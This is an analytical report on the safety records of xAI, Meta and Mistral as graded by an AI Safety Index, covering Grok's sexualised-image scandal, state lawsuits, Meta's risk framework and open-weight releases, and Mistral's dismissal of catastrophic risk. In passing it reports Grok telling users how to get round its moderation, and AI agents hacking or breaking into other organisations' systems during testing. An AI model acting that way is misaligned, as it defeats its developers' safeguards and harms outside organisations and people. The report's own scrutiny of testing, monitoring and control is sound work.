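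One reviewer said that xAI's risk assessment had "gaping holes", and the clearest is the lack of any test of AI research ability. A model that could do much of an AI researcher's work might help its developer build successors faster than anyone could check them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported tests of this ability for the models covered by the Index. xAI was among the five companies that did not, most of which have published almost nothing about dangerous capabilities.

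xAI pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems, with rewards of up to $20,000, but the programme covers only ordinary security problems and explicitly excludes the behaviour of the models. A hacker who found a way into other people's accounts could earn thousands of dollars. Someone who found a prompt that made Grok explain how to culture a pathogen would not qualify. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that reliably defeats its safeguards against harmful biology questions.

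There is a little evidence of outside scrutiny. A May 2026 headline on the Claims Journal page lists xAI, Microsoft and Google among companies that would give the government early access to their models. This access could be valuable, but the public will learn little from it unless somebody publishes the results.

### The missing survey reply

The Future of Life Institute also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. On its own, this is weak evidence that no such team exists. But the institute's survey had nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams, and xAI didn't answer it, for the first time since the Index's first edition. The company could have addressed the point quickly by listing its safety staff.

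xAI may simply have been careful about making new public statements, as companies often are during a merger or before a share sale. The institute sent out the survey on 20 April, while SpaceX was absorbing xAI and preparing to sell shares. xAI could still have pointed the institute to something it had already published about its safety staff. I would expect a developer with a substantial team to have done so, because employers usually like to advertise such teams to the researchers they want to hire.

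### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Some of the missing information may come out in court. On 9 June 2026, six days after the Index stopped collecting evidence, the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court. According to his complaint, Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early employee and soon rose to a senior position. He alleges he repeatedly warned that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" it would break the law, in ways ranging from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

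Kim blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, for this rather than Musk. He says that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing, but that Ba ignored those instructions and rejected Kim's proposals for safeguards. Kim alleges that Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal reported that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

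If Kim is right, the lack of a named decision-maker in xAI's framework had practical consequences. In his account, the owner wanted testing and an engineer wanted to do it, but a manager between them could block it because no written procedure prohibited that. Kim is only one side of the dispute, and he is seeking damages. Shortly before he sued, the Center for AI Safety announced that he was its new president. That job gives him a reason to present his departure as a matter of principle, but it also suggests that people who work on AI safety take him seriously.

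The case may not settle whether xAI neglected safety. Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge, so the central question is why Ba fired him. A jury could find that Ba punished him for complaining without deciding whether the complaints were correct, or that Ba had another reason even if the safety work was very poor. Internal messages and Kim's unused presentation would probably be more informative than the verdict, if the court makes them public. They would describe xAI before September 2025, two months before it published the card for Grok 4.1.

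### How the image episode unfolded

The best-known complaint against xAI is about Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, which included a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 15 other groups asked state and federal authorities to investigate the mode. They argued that it let users make fake nude images of celebrities and private citizens, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*.

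That December, xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users, according to Virginia's lawsuit. People could now take an ordinary photograph of a woman, ask Grok to undress her, and post the result on the same social network. An international scandal followed within weeks. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and 35 attorneys general (the chief legal officers of American states and territories), including those of conservative states such as Utah, Kansas and North Dakota, wrote to xAI. According to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*, they asked how the company would stop Grok from making such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content.

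The company first responded publicly on 4 January, warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. It also limited image generation to paying customers, which Virginia argues "simply made that generation profitable". On 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Journalists at the Guardian soon found that the separate Grok app would still make such images, which people could then post on X. In early February Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

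### Where the 3 million figure comes from

From 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, Grok made and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children, according to a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. Almost everyone who describes the scale of the episode uses these figures. Virginia and Oregon both rely on the study, as did one of the newspaper reports in the evidence for the AI Safety Index, so their agreement doesn't corroborate it.

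The Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon AG suit against Grok to protect children* (2026) states that Grok made roughly 190 sexualised images a minute, and one of a child every 41 seconds. Both figures restate the same two estimates, averaged over eleven days.

The totals are estimates. Researchers usually produce such figures by classifying a sample of images and scaling up, which works well when what they are measuring is common. Bloomberg reported about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period, while the 3 million estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour. I think the two figures agree quite well, since they cover different periods and may use different definitions.

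Scaling up from a sample is less reliable when the thing counted is rare, and images that appeared to depict children made up less than 1% of the estimated total. Researchers checking 10,000 of the sexualised images would expect to find about 77 that appeared to depict children. Chance alone could change that number by 10% or 20%, and mistakes about age could change it further, since it is hard to tell whether an artificial face looks 17 or 19. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, Grok would have been making more than 200 such images a day.

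IBTimes UK's *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection Laws* points out that "sexualised" can also cover much more than nudity, and that nobody knows how many different people appear in the images or how widely they spread. One of the study's findings depends less on extrapolation. Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the researchers themselves identified were still publicly available on X at least a week later.

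### The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon

Private lawsuits began in January 2026 with a proposed class action in California. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Baltimore sued in March, becoming the largest city to do so. In one individual case, a woman in Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images. By November the company faced more than a dozen suits from individuals, according to NDTV.

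On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Their attorneys general, Jay Jones and Dan Rayfield, both Democrats, brought separate cases under consumer protection law, so the main issue is whether the company misled people about its safeguards. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, a court order to stop the practices and the surrender of any profits from them, according to AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode' lawsuit against Elon Musk's businesses*.

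Some of Virginia's evidence comes from xAI itself, which has published some of its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Virginia alleges that in these prompts xAI told Grok to "assume good intent", and told it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age. Most of the companies in the Index don't publish their system prompts, so Virginia would have found it harder to make this argument against them. An embarrassing disclosure is therefore not always a sign that a company is worse than competitors that disclose less.

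The two US states suing SpaceX allege that safety testing was inadequate and that the team testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three people, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*. If true, that is a very small team for a product available to everyone on a major social network. However, other staff may build the safeguards, and xAI could also have hired contractors for testing. The claim may come from press reports rather than company records, since AP notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations. It is also unclear whether the team tested only image filters or Grok's resistance to every kind of misuse.

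American internet companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Oregon also alleges that xAI sent the center more than 135,000 reports, of which fewer than 13,500 were initially usable, and that the rest lacked basic information, such as the location details that police need. This allegation should be easier to check, because the center should have records that confirm or refute it.

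### The company's reply

SpaceXSI says that sexual content involving minors, real or AI-generated, is abhorrent, and that neither this nor explicit images of real people made without their consent have any place on X or in Grok. It blames users who deliberately broke its terms of service and bypassed its safeguards. The company told Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*, that automated filters check every prompt before Grok makes an image, and every image afterwards. It says it promptly strengthened these protections when people found ways to misuse the tool, and that it continues to adjust them. It is also suing at least two people it accuses of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

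This defence is partly fair, since people do go to great lengths to get round filters and a company can't anticipate every trick, but it doesn't really answer the claim about design. Virginia alleges that most major AI developers built their products to be unable to make sexualised images, in order to avoid this problem, and that xAI advertised that its product could make them. A company that sells a nudity mode and also lets people edit photographs of strangers needs a filter that can distinguish a consenting adult from everybody else. Grok couldn't reliably do this even in February, when Reuters' reporters told it that the people in the pictures had not consented.

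Checking every prompt and image offers little protection unless the filters are strict enough. Virginia's investigators reportedly found cases in which Grok told users how to get round its moderation. Neither state has proved its allegations, and a court may judge the company's promises more generously.

SpaceXSI's November reply to lawsuits about sexual images describes only changes related to images. That focus is understandable, but the reply doesn't mention the main things the Index's reviewers had asked for in July: new safety staff, a person with the authority to stop a release, and tests of AI research ability.

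### Musk's warnings and the company's policies

Musk has been concerned about AI since before xAI existed, and he has sometimes acted on that concern. He personally supported SB 1047, a California bill on severe risks from advanced AI. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described xAI as largely silent on most policy questions, and saw a gap between what Musk says and what the company says and does.

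xAI has also challenged state AI laws in court. In April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which the state describes as a ban on algorithmic discrimination. xAI called the law "an effort to embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). In July it sued Minnesota over a law that allows penalties of up to $500,000 each time an AI tool lets someone expose a real person's intimate parts in a picture. The company argues that the law is too broad and could penalise harmless images. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, but in October an appeals court blocked its use against xAI while the case continues.

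Both lawsuits are consistent with Musk's fears of catastrophe. Someone could sincerely believe that AI might escape human control and still think that Colorado's rules on discrimination are a mistake. It is harder to reconcile his views with the fact that xAI reported no tests of whether a model can help to build its own successor, since someone worried about losing control of AI should especially want to know this.

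### What image moderation can tell us about catastrophic risk

The Grok images harmed real people and largely explain xAI's F for current harms. They are less clearly evidence of how well the company has prepared for a biological attack or a model that escapes human control.

One reason not to judge xAI by the image scandal alone is that the scandal seems to have begun with a choice about what to allow. xAI wanted Grok to be less restrictive than its competitors, particularly about sex, and a company can take that view while still refusing to help anyone make a weapon. The evidence behind the Index offers some support for this distinction. On a test of hazardous virology questions that a model should refuse, Grok 4.3 let through about 44%. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well, at 42%, but GPT-5.5 let through 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly all of them.

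I wouldn't put too much weight on this single result. Developers may block some dangerous questions with separate filters that the test doesn't capture, and a patient attacker could do a lot with answers to 44% of the questions. Grok 4.3 also did badly on a related test of whether a model acting as an agent resists malicious users and hidden instructions. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge Grok's biological safeguards by its image filters.

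The episode is better evidence about how the company makes decisions. Consumer groups had publicly warned about non-consensual nudity four months before xAI gave its image tools to every user. The company might have considered the warning and decided its filters were good enough, or it might have ignored the warning. Either way, whatever process it had for weighing a known danger before a launch didn't work. The same managers may well decide how to respond to a worrying result on a biology test.

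Oregon's claim about unusable reports could matter for similar reasons. If someone tried to use Grok to plan an attack, the company might need to give police a name and location within hours. A reporting system that omits these details from nine in ten reports would be a serious weakness for any type of crime.

The company's habit of fixing problems after release is also much more dangerous for some harms than for others. By its own account, it tightened protections after people had found ways to misuse Grok. This is a bad approach for images, but it eventually reduces the harm because each new filter prevents some later abuse. It would not work if a model had already helped someone release a virus. The company has to prepare for that kind of danger before launch, when someone there must be willing and able to block the release.

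## Meta

Eight companies appeared in both of the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, and only Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, raised its score. Critics used to treat it as the clearest case of a rich developer that dismissed catastrophic risk. It now publishes a detailed safety framework and long reports on its models. Meta plans capital spending of up to $145 billion in 2026, so it can afford this work. It is harder to tell whether Meta now gives safety more weight when it decides what to release.

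### From Llama to Muse

Meta made its name in AI by giving models away. It released the first open-weight Llama model in 2023, but the Llama family ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*. The company then hired a new team of researchers, formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and began to favour proprietary models that it could charge for. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

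Muse Spark, the first model of the new line, came out in April 2026. Meta claimed that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta has since gone back to releasing some weights. It opened Muse Glimmer in August, and in October it released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most powerful open-weight model ever from an American company, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). Through its own service, Meta offers the models that its *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as its most capable.

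### The earlier case against Meta

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was probably the best-known sceptic at any large developer. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", partly because language models lacked abilities that even a cat has. Someone who believes this has little reason to test models for the ability to escape human control. But LeCun worked on long-term research, so his opinions are weak evidence of how carefully other teams at Meta prepared their releases.

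Meta's position on regulation added to the suspicion. In July 2025 it declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the law it was meant to explain. A company can hold that view and still test its models thoroughly, and Meta is still bound by the law. But it passed up an easy way to make a public commitment.

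The most serious complaint was that Meta could not withdraw Llama after releasing its weights, even if someone found that it could help to grow a dangerous virus. Meta cannot withdraw Muse Spark Open either. That model has 816 billion parameters, but two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers can hold it in memory, according to Mint.

### The argument for open weights

Zuckerberg defended openness in an August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. His main fear is that a few institutions will control superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, and he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, quote him rejecting the idea that "an extreme concentration of power" is the only safe path.

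This is a serious argument. If three companies ran the only highly capable models, a hospital or a small country would need their permission to use one, and the companies' home governments could press them to refuse. If one company had trained a hidden bias into its model, outsiders would struggle to find it. Open weights reduce all of these dangers, because anyone can keep a copy that nobody else can withdraw or secretly alter, and researchers can examine it without permission. Attackers get the model too, but software makers can use it to find and fix security flaws in their products.

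The argument is much stronger for hacking than for biology. A company can often fix its software within days, but nobody can quickly protect eight billion people against a new virus. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, however many people use the same model for good purposes.

Spreading power also does little about a system that nobody can control. Platformer, a technology newsletter, made this objection to the essay, saying Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power rather than whether people can control what they build. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded by calling on governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

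Meta has a good defence against criticism of a particular release, because Chinese developers already give away strong models and an attacker who could not download Muse would download one of those. The added danger depends on how much better Muse is than those models at the harmful task, and may be close to zero. This defence weakens if Meta overtakes the Chinese models.

Meta doesn't fully follow its own argument. It sells access to its best models but keeps the weights, which leaves the power over those models with Meta. Its safety framework also allows for giving defenders special access to a model that is very good at hacking. Open release makes that impossible, because attackers can download the weights the same day.

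### The 2026 framework

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 and replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack and loss of control. For each danger, staff describe a catastrophic outcome, work out the events that could lead to it, and list the abilities a model would need in order to help. They then test the model, usually without its safeguards, and rate it "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". A high rating means that releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and a critical rating can mean that even continuing to develop it could.

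Some of the tests come with numbers, though Meta presents several of these as examples that it may revise.

| Danger | What triggers closer testing | What Meta requires or does next |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Solving at least 75% of any category of simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each | Treats the model as "high", and does not deploy it, until harder tests are complete |
| Chemical and biological weapons | No published score | For models above "moderate", at least 80% refusals or safe answers on a set of hazardous biology questions, and 40% under attack |
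| Loss of control | Reliably completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, among other abilities | Harder tests, with at least 40% on a test of honesty and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour |

The cyber rule is the most useful to outsiders, who could run similar puzzles to check whether Meta's rating looks right. The biology numbers are about safeguards, and Meta doesn't say how much a model must know about growing a pathogen before it counts as "high". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds, which is fair for biology but too sweeping for cyber attack. The biology rule is also fairly lenient, because a model could satisfy it and still give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions once an attacker used familiar tricks.

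Meta made its ratings easier to trigger in the new version. They used to depend mainly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and hardly any model would, because an attacker could nearly always use a competitor's instead. Now the model only has to be a material factor. This is a real improvement, because Meta can no longer excuse a model on the grounds that somebody else's is just as dangerous.

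But Meta also softened its response to models rated high or critical risk. It changed the instruction for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still promises to deploy a high-risk model only when safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and to continue developing a critical one only if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

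The Index's reviewers count Meta among the companies that have weakened their pause commitments, and the change makes Meta's promise harder to enforce. Critics could prove a breach of the old rule just by showing that work had continued, but under the new one they would have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, and Meta holds most of the evidence.

In its security rules, Meta promises extra protection against theft of the weights of high models without qualification, but oddly promises it for critical models, which are more dangerous, only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This may be a drafting mistake, but Meta ought to correct it.

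### Who can stop a release

Unlike xAI, Meta says who decides. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's rating, and either can ask for more tests or safeguards. This makes it much easier to hold someone responsible. It also gives the final say to an executive with a strong interest in launching, because Alexandr Wang took charge of the laboratory that builds the models when he became Chief AI Officer in 2025.

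The Index's reviewers objected that the framework gave Meta's board no power over deployment. Zuckerberg has since partly addressed this. In August he said that the board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The board may still not be able to block a release. Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

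### What Meta has reported about its models

Meta now promises a preparedness report for every release that meets its definition of frontier AI. Muse Wonder should qualify, because Meta calls it more capable than any of its earlier releases. Muse Ember, which Meta announced in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), may not qualify.

Meta's staff judged the remaining risk of using Muse Spark in the company's own assistant to be acceptable, according to the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Fortune reported that the model refused 98% of requests on one benchmark related to biological weapons. That is far above the framework's 80% minimum, although the two figures may come from different tests. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same ratings to a version in which several AI agents work on a problem together.

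The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 is more informative. Meta (2026) disclosed that the model reached the "high" threshold before safeguards. It stayed at "moderate or lower" for loss of control, so the high rating must have been for cyber attack, chemical and biological weapons, or both. Meta concluded that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model. A company that wanted only reassuring paperwork would have had an obvious reason to avoid the high rating.

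Meta has made some use of outside work. One of its tests for Muse Spark was PropensityBench, which researchers at the University of Maryland and the data company Scale AI jointly developed. But Meta's own scientists ran the test, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, so this was not external testing in the usual sense. Meta had also bought nearly half of Scale AI, which Wang used to run, in 2025.

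The Index's reviewers agreed that Meta had increased its internal and external evaluations, but found none that tested for manipulation. They credited Meta for paying outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks, which xAI's programme excludes.

Muse Spark Open is the hardest release to assess. Three months earlier, Muse Spark 1.1 had needed safeguards to bring its risk level down from "high". Meta can't keep its filters on a downloaded copy. It says in its framework that for open-weight releases it will consider attackers who can retrain a model, for instance to stop it refusing requests.

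Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model passed its release criteria, according to Mint. If the model is about as capable as Muse Spark 1.1, training it to refuse is unlikely to be enough. Meta might have kept dangerous biology out of the training data, or found that this version was less capable in the areas that mattered. The most useful evidence would be how well the model does on biology and hacking tasks after a competent team has spent a few weeks retraining it to help with them.

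### How much the Index rating improved

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Index, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9. The increase in its score to 1.32 is better evidence of progress, though Meta remains well behind Google DeepMind.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after its change of leadership. They praised Meta's analysis of how disasters could happen, and its best grade was a C- for its framework. But Meta got an F for existential safety, and the reviewers still described its stance on safety regulation as adversarial. They saw only evidence from before June, so the grades don't reflect the "high" rating for Muse Spark 1.1 or the new role for the board.

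### Child safety and dissent

One of the Index's reviewers called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing the $375 million jury finding and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters reported that internal guidelines had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the guidelines were genuine and said it had removed those passages.

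This tells us little about Meta's biology tests, but it shows why a company's written rules need close reading. Meta's own rules for its chatbots permitted the harm. A framework that lets a model give unsafe answers to up to 20% of ordinary questions about dangerous biology deserves the same scrutiny.

The reviewers objected to Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and to other cases in which it had suppressed dissent. The best-known dispute is with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who criticised the company in a memoir. In March 2025 Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that temporarily stopped her from promoting the book. Meta said the book mixed old claims with false accusations about its executives. The case could easily discourage an engineer with doubts about a Muse release from voicing them, though it wasn't mainly about AI safety.

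The new framework may not reassure that engineer. Meta promises confidential reporting and protection from retaliation, but every report will eventually reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who believes those two executives approved a dangerous model would therefore be reporting the concern to them.

### Has Meta changed its priorities, or its paperwork?

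A decision that costs Meta money is better evidence of its priorities than a new policy, and Zuckerberg says Meta has made such a decision. In a post of 15 September 2026, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. This Muse was Meta's personal AI agent, according to Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026), and not the Muse Spark model.

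A delay of several months sets a company back when competitors are launching every few weeks, so Meta deserves some credit for it. But products slip for many reasons, and only Meta knows how much of the delay came from safety work. Meta would have wanted to secure a personal agent even if it cared nothing about catastrophe, because customers would leave if a hidden instruction on a web page could make the agent reveal their private messages. The claim would be much more convincing if Meta published what its testers found and what it changed before launch.

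Zuckerberg argues that incentives make developers careful anyway, since people won't use agents that disobey them and companies face liability for harm. He is probably right about many everyday failures, but the incentives are weaker when the customer is the dangerous person. Somebody trying to make a weapon wants an agent that does exactly what he asks, and the victims of an attack may never have used Meta's products. Liability helps, but a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

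He also says that Meta has committed "the significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than racing to build AI that improves itself. This could matter a great deal, but Meta might be able to keep the promise without giving anything up, because serving billions of users already takes enormous computing power. The share that goes to safety research would be better evidence of how much weight Meta gives to safety.

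Every Muse model in these reports received an acceptable risk rating and was released. Good safeguards would produce that result, but so would a process that never rejects a model. One published case of the Director of Alignment and Risk holding back a model that the product teams wanted to launch would help more than another framework to show which explanation is right. So would tests by an outside group before a model's release, with permission to publish whatever it found.

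Meta's response to its own failures will be another test of how seriously it takes safety. It disclosed an incident during testing in August 2026, in which one of its models reportedly hacked a company, according to Fortune. Under its framework, Meta should update a model's preparedness report after a major incident. A useful update would include what the model did, how long staff took to notice and whether earlier tests had given any warning. If it only described the new safeguards in general terms, it might be mainly for show.

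The wording of the next framework will matter too. In October, Meta said Muse Spark Open had passed criteria from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which may be a revised and renamed version of April's policy. Meta has promised to publish a justification whenever it changes the rules. If it has added a biology threshold or restored the instruction to stop, that would be good evidence it takes the criticism seriously. It would be a reason for suspicion if Meta has loosened a rule that a recent model would have failed.

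Staff could answer many of these questions directly, because they know whether anyone has ever successfully argued for delaying a model. Meta could release current and former employees from non-disparagement terms when they speak about AI safety. This would do Meta almost no harm if employees mostly have good things to say.

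## Mistral

Mistral received the lowest score of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, 0.33 out of 4.3. It is the only one of the nine based in the European Union, which has one of the strictest AI laws in the world. The law has not produced a better score because its heaviest safety duties apply only to the most capable models, much of the resulting paperwork goes to regulators, and the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until two months after the Index stopped collecting evidence.

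Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Mensch is chief executive and Lample is chief scientist. The company is best known for open-weight models, and it presents itself to European companies and governments as an alternative to American suppliers.

### Is Mistral well-resourced?

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral calls it the largest equity round a European technology company has ever completed. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that American investors held less than 30% of the company, and that Mistral would have preferred European money but could not find enough. The French state is also a customer,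 having signed an agreement for the armed forces to use Mistral's models.

This is a lot of money for a three-year-old company, but not compared with what its American competitors spend. Meta planned to spend about €3 billion every nine days in 2026. Mistral trained its newest model, Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centres, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. It plans to have one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reported. The United States already has 25 gigawatts for AI, according to Semafor's *Europe should build AI*.

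Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, with 38 points on its general index. At least five Chinese open models scored higher, between 39 and 46, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* in Tom's Hardware.

Mistral is therefore at the bottom of the range of well-resourced actors, but it probably still counts as one. It can afford some safety work. Thirty safety researchers at €300,000 each would cost €9 million a year, or 0.3% of what the company raised in September.

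### What the reviewers found

Mistral got a D- for information sharing and an F in the other five domains. Given its overall score, its average across those five can't have been much above 0.26, so most of the individual grades in them were probably Fs.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no safety framework at Mistral and no strategy for controlling very capable AI. They gave the company a little credit for signing the Seoul commitments and similar pledges, though one dismissed such signatures as "generic". Mistral also publishes neither its system prompts nor a description of how its models should behave. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero on a question about which public datasets it had used most for training.

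Secrecy could explain these gaps, but it can't so easily explain why Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks.

Mistral replied that its customers should decide what is safe. It told Axios that businesses choose how to retrain and deploy its open models and can build in the controls they need. It objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". If Mistral deliberately leaves it to customers to add some refusals, a low benchmark score partly reflects that choice.

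Leaving safeguards to customers is a reasonable way to handle many everyday harms. A bank, for example, knows better than Mistral what its chatbot should say about mortgages. This approach doesn't work for catastrophic misuse, because the bank's filters don't affect a copy of the model on an attacker's computer. Customers also can't be expected to find out whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

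### Why Mensch plays down catastrophe

The reviewers called Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies about the risks of advanced AI. Mensch has explained his views at some length, mostly in French interviews.

He thinks the main danger is that a few companies will control AI. In October 2026 he told the radio station France Inter that two or three companies could end up with a technology that produces a large part of the world's economic growth, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). In February he said the real risk was AI's enormous influence on how people think and vote, and described ChatGPT and Grok as possible instruments of thought control. He said the people who own these tools are the same people who warn about extinction. He called their warnings mostly a calculated distraction and the extreme risks "science fiction", as Ta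 Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026) reported.

In a television interview on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Mensch said that agents with many tools may do things nobody expects, but he blamed the developers. He said the American safety debate had served as cover for "the negligence of some of our competitors", according to *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*. He proposes containing and monitoring agents better, without slowing development. In October he added that AI is still software, which runs on physical machines that its operators can switch off. He also suspects that large companies stress the dangers because strict rules would keep out competitors.

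Some of this is persuasive, because concentrated power is a real danger and several of the incidents involved mistakes that careful engineers could have avoided. In one set of cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic*, a test environment was connected to the internet when it should have been cut off.

The suspicion about motives is weaker. Semafor notes that many senior figures in AI were already worried in 2019, before the industry had much to sell. Mensch has commercial motives too, since he sells open models to customers who fear dependence on America. A danger can also be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit.

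An off switch also helps only if somebody realises it is needed. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company found it only months later, when it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. The switch is even less useful to Mistral, which can't turn off the copies of Large 4 that people have downloaded.

Mensch's proposed remedy, containment and monitoring, is a good argument for Mistral to publish more. The company could describe how it contains and monitors its own agents, so that others could check whether it does better than the competitors he calls negligent.

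The company's ambitions are also hard to reconcile with "science fiction". In May 2026 Lample said that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence would probably arrive very soon and that Europe must have access to it, according to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*. Mensch agrees that Europe needs it, because Europe's adversaries will use AI. In November he called it "a complete trap" for Europe to build industrial products on foreign models, as DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează* reported. It is consistent to believe that superintelligence is near and that people will control it easily, but anyone trying to build it on that belief ought to be able to explain how the control would work.

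### What European law requires

The AI Act places some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risk of severe harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless they have systemic risk.

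The voluntary code of practice of July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), a developer writes a safety framework covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer decides before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, and sends the framework and a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. Mistral signed the code, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

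As a signatory, Mistral is committed to much of this only if one of its models counts as having systemic risk. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 3.0* classifies the December 2025 model simply as a "General Purpose AI Model". News.at could not determine Large 4's classification from the company's documents.

A rough calculation suggests that Large 4 is probably over the threshold. If each of the 3,800 chips used to train it performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible for this type of chip, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 30 days. Developers often train their largest models for longer than that, but Mistral hasn't said how long the training took. A developer can also try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk.

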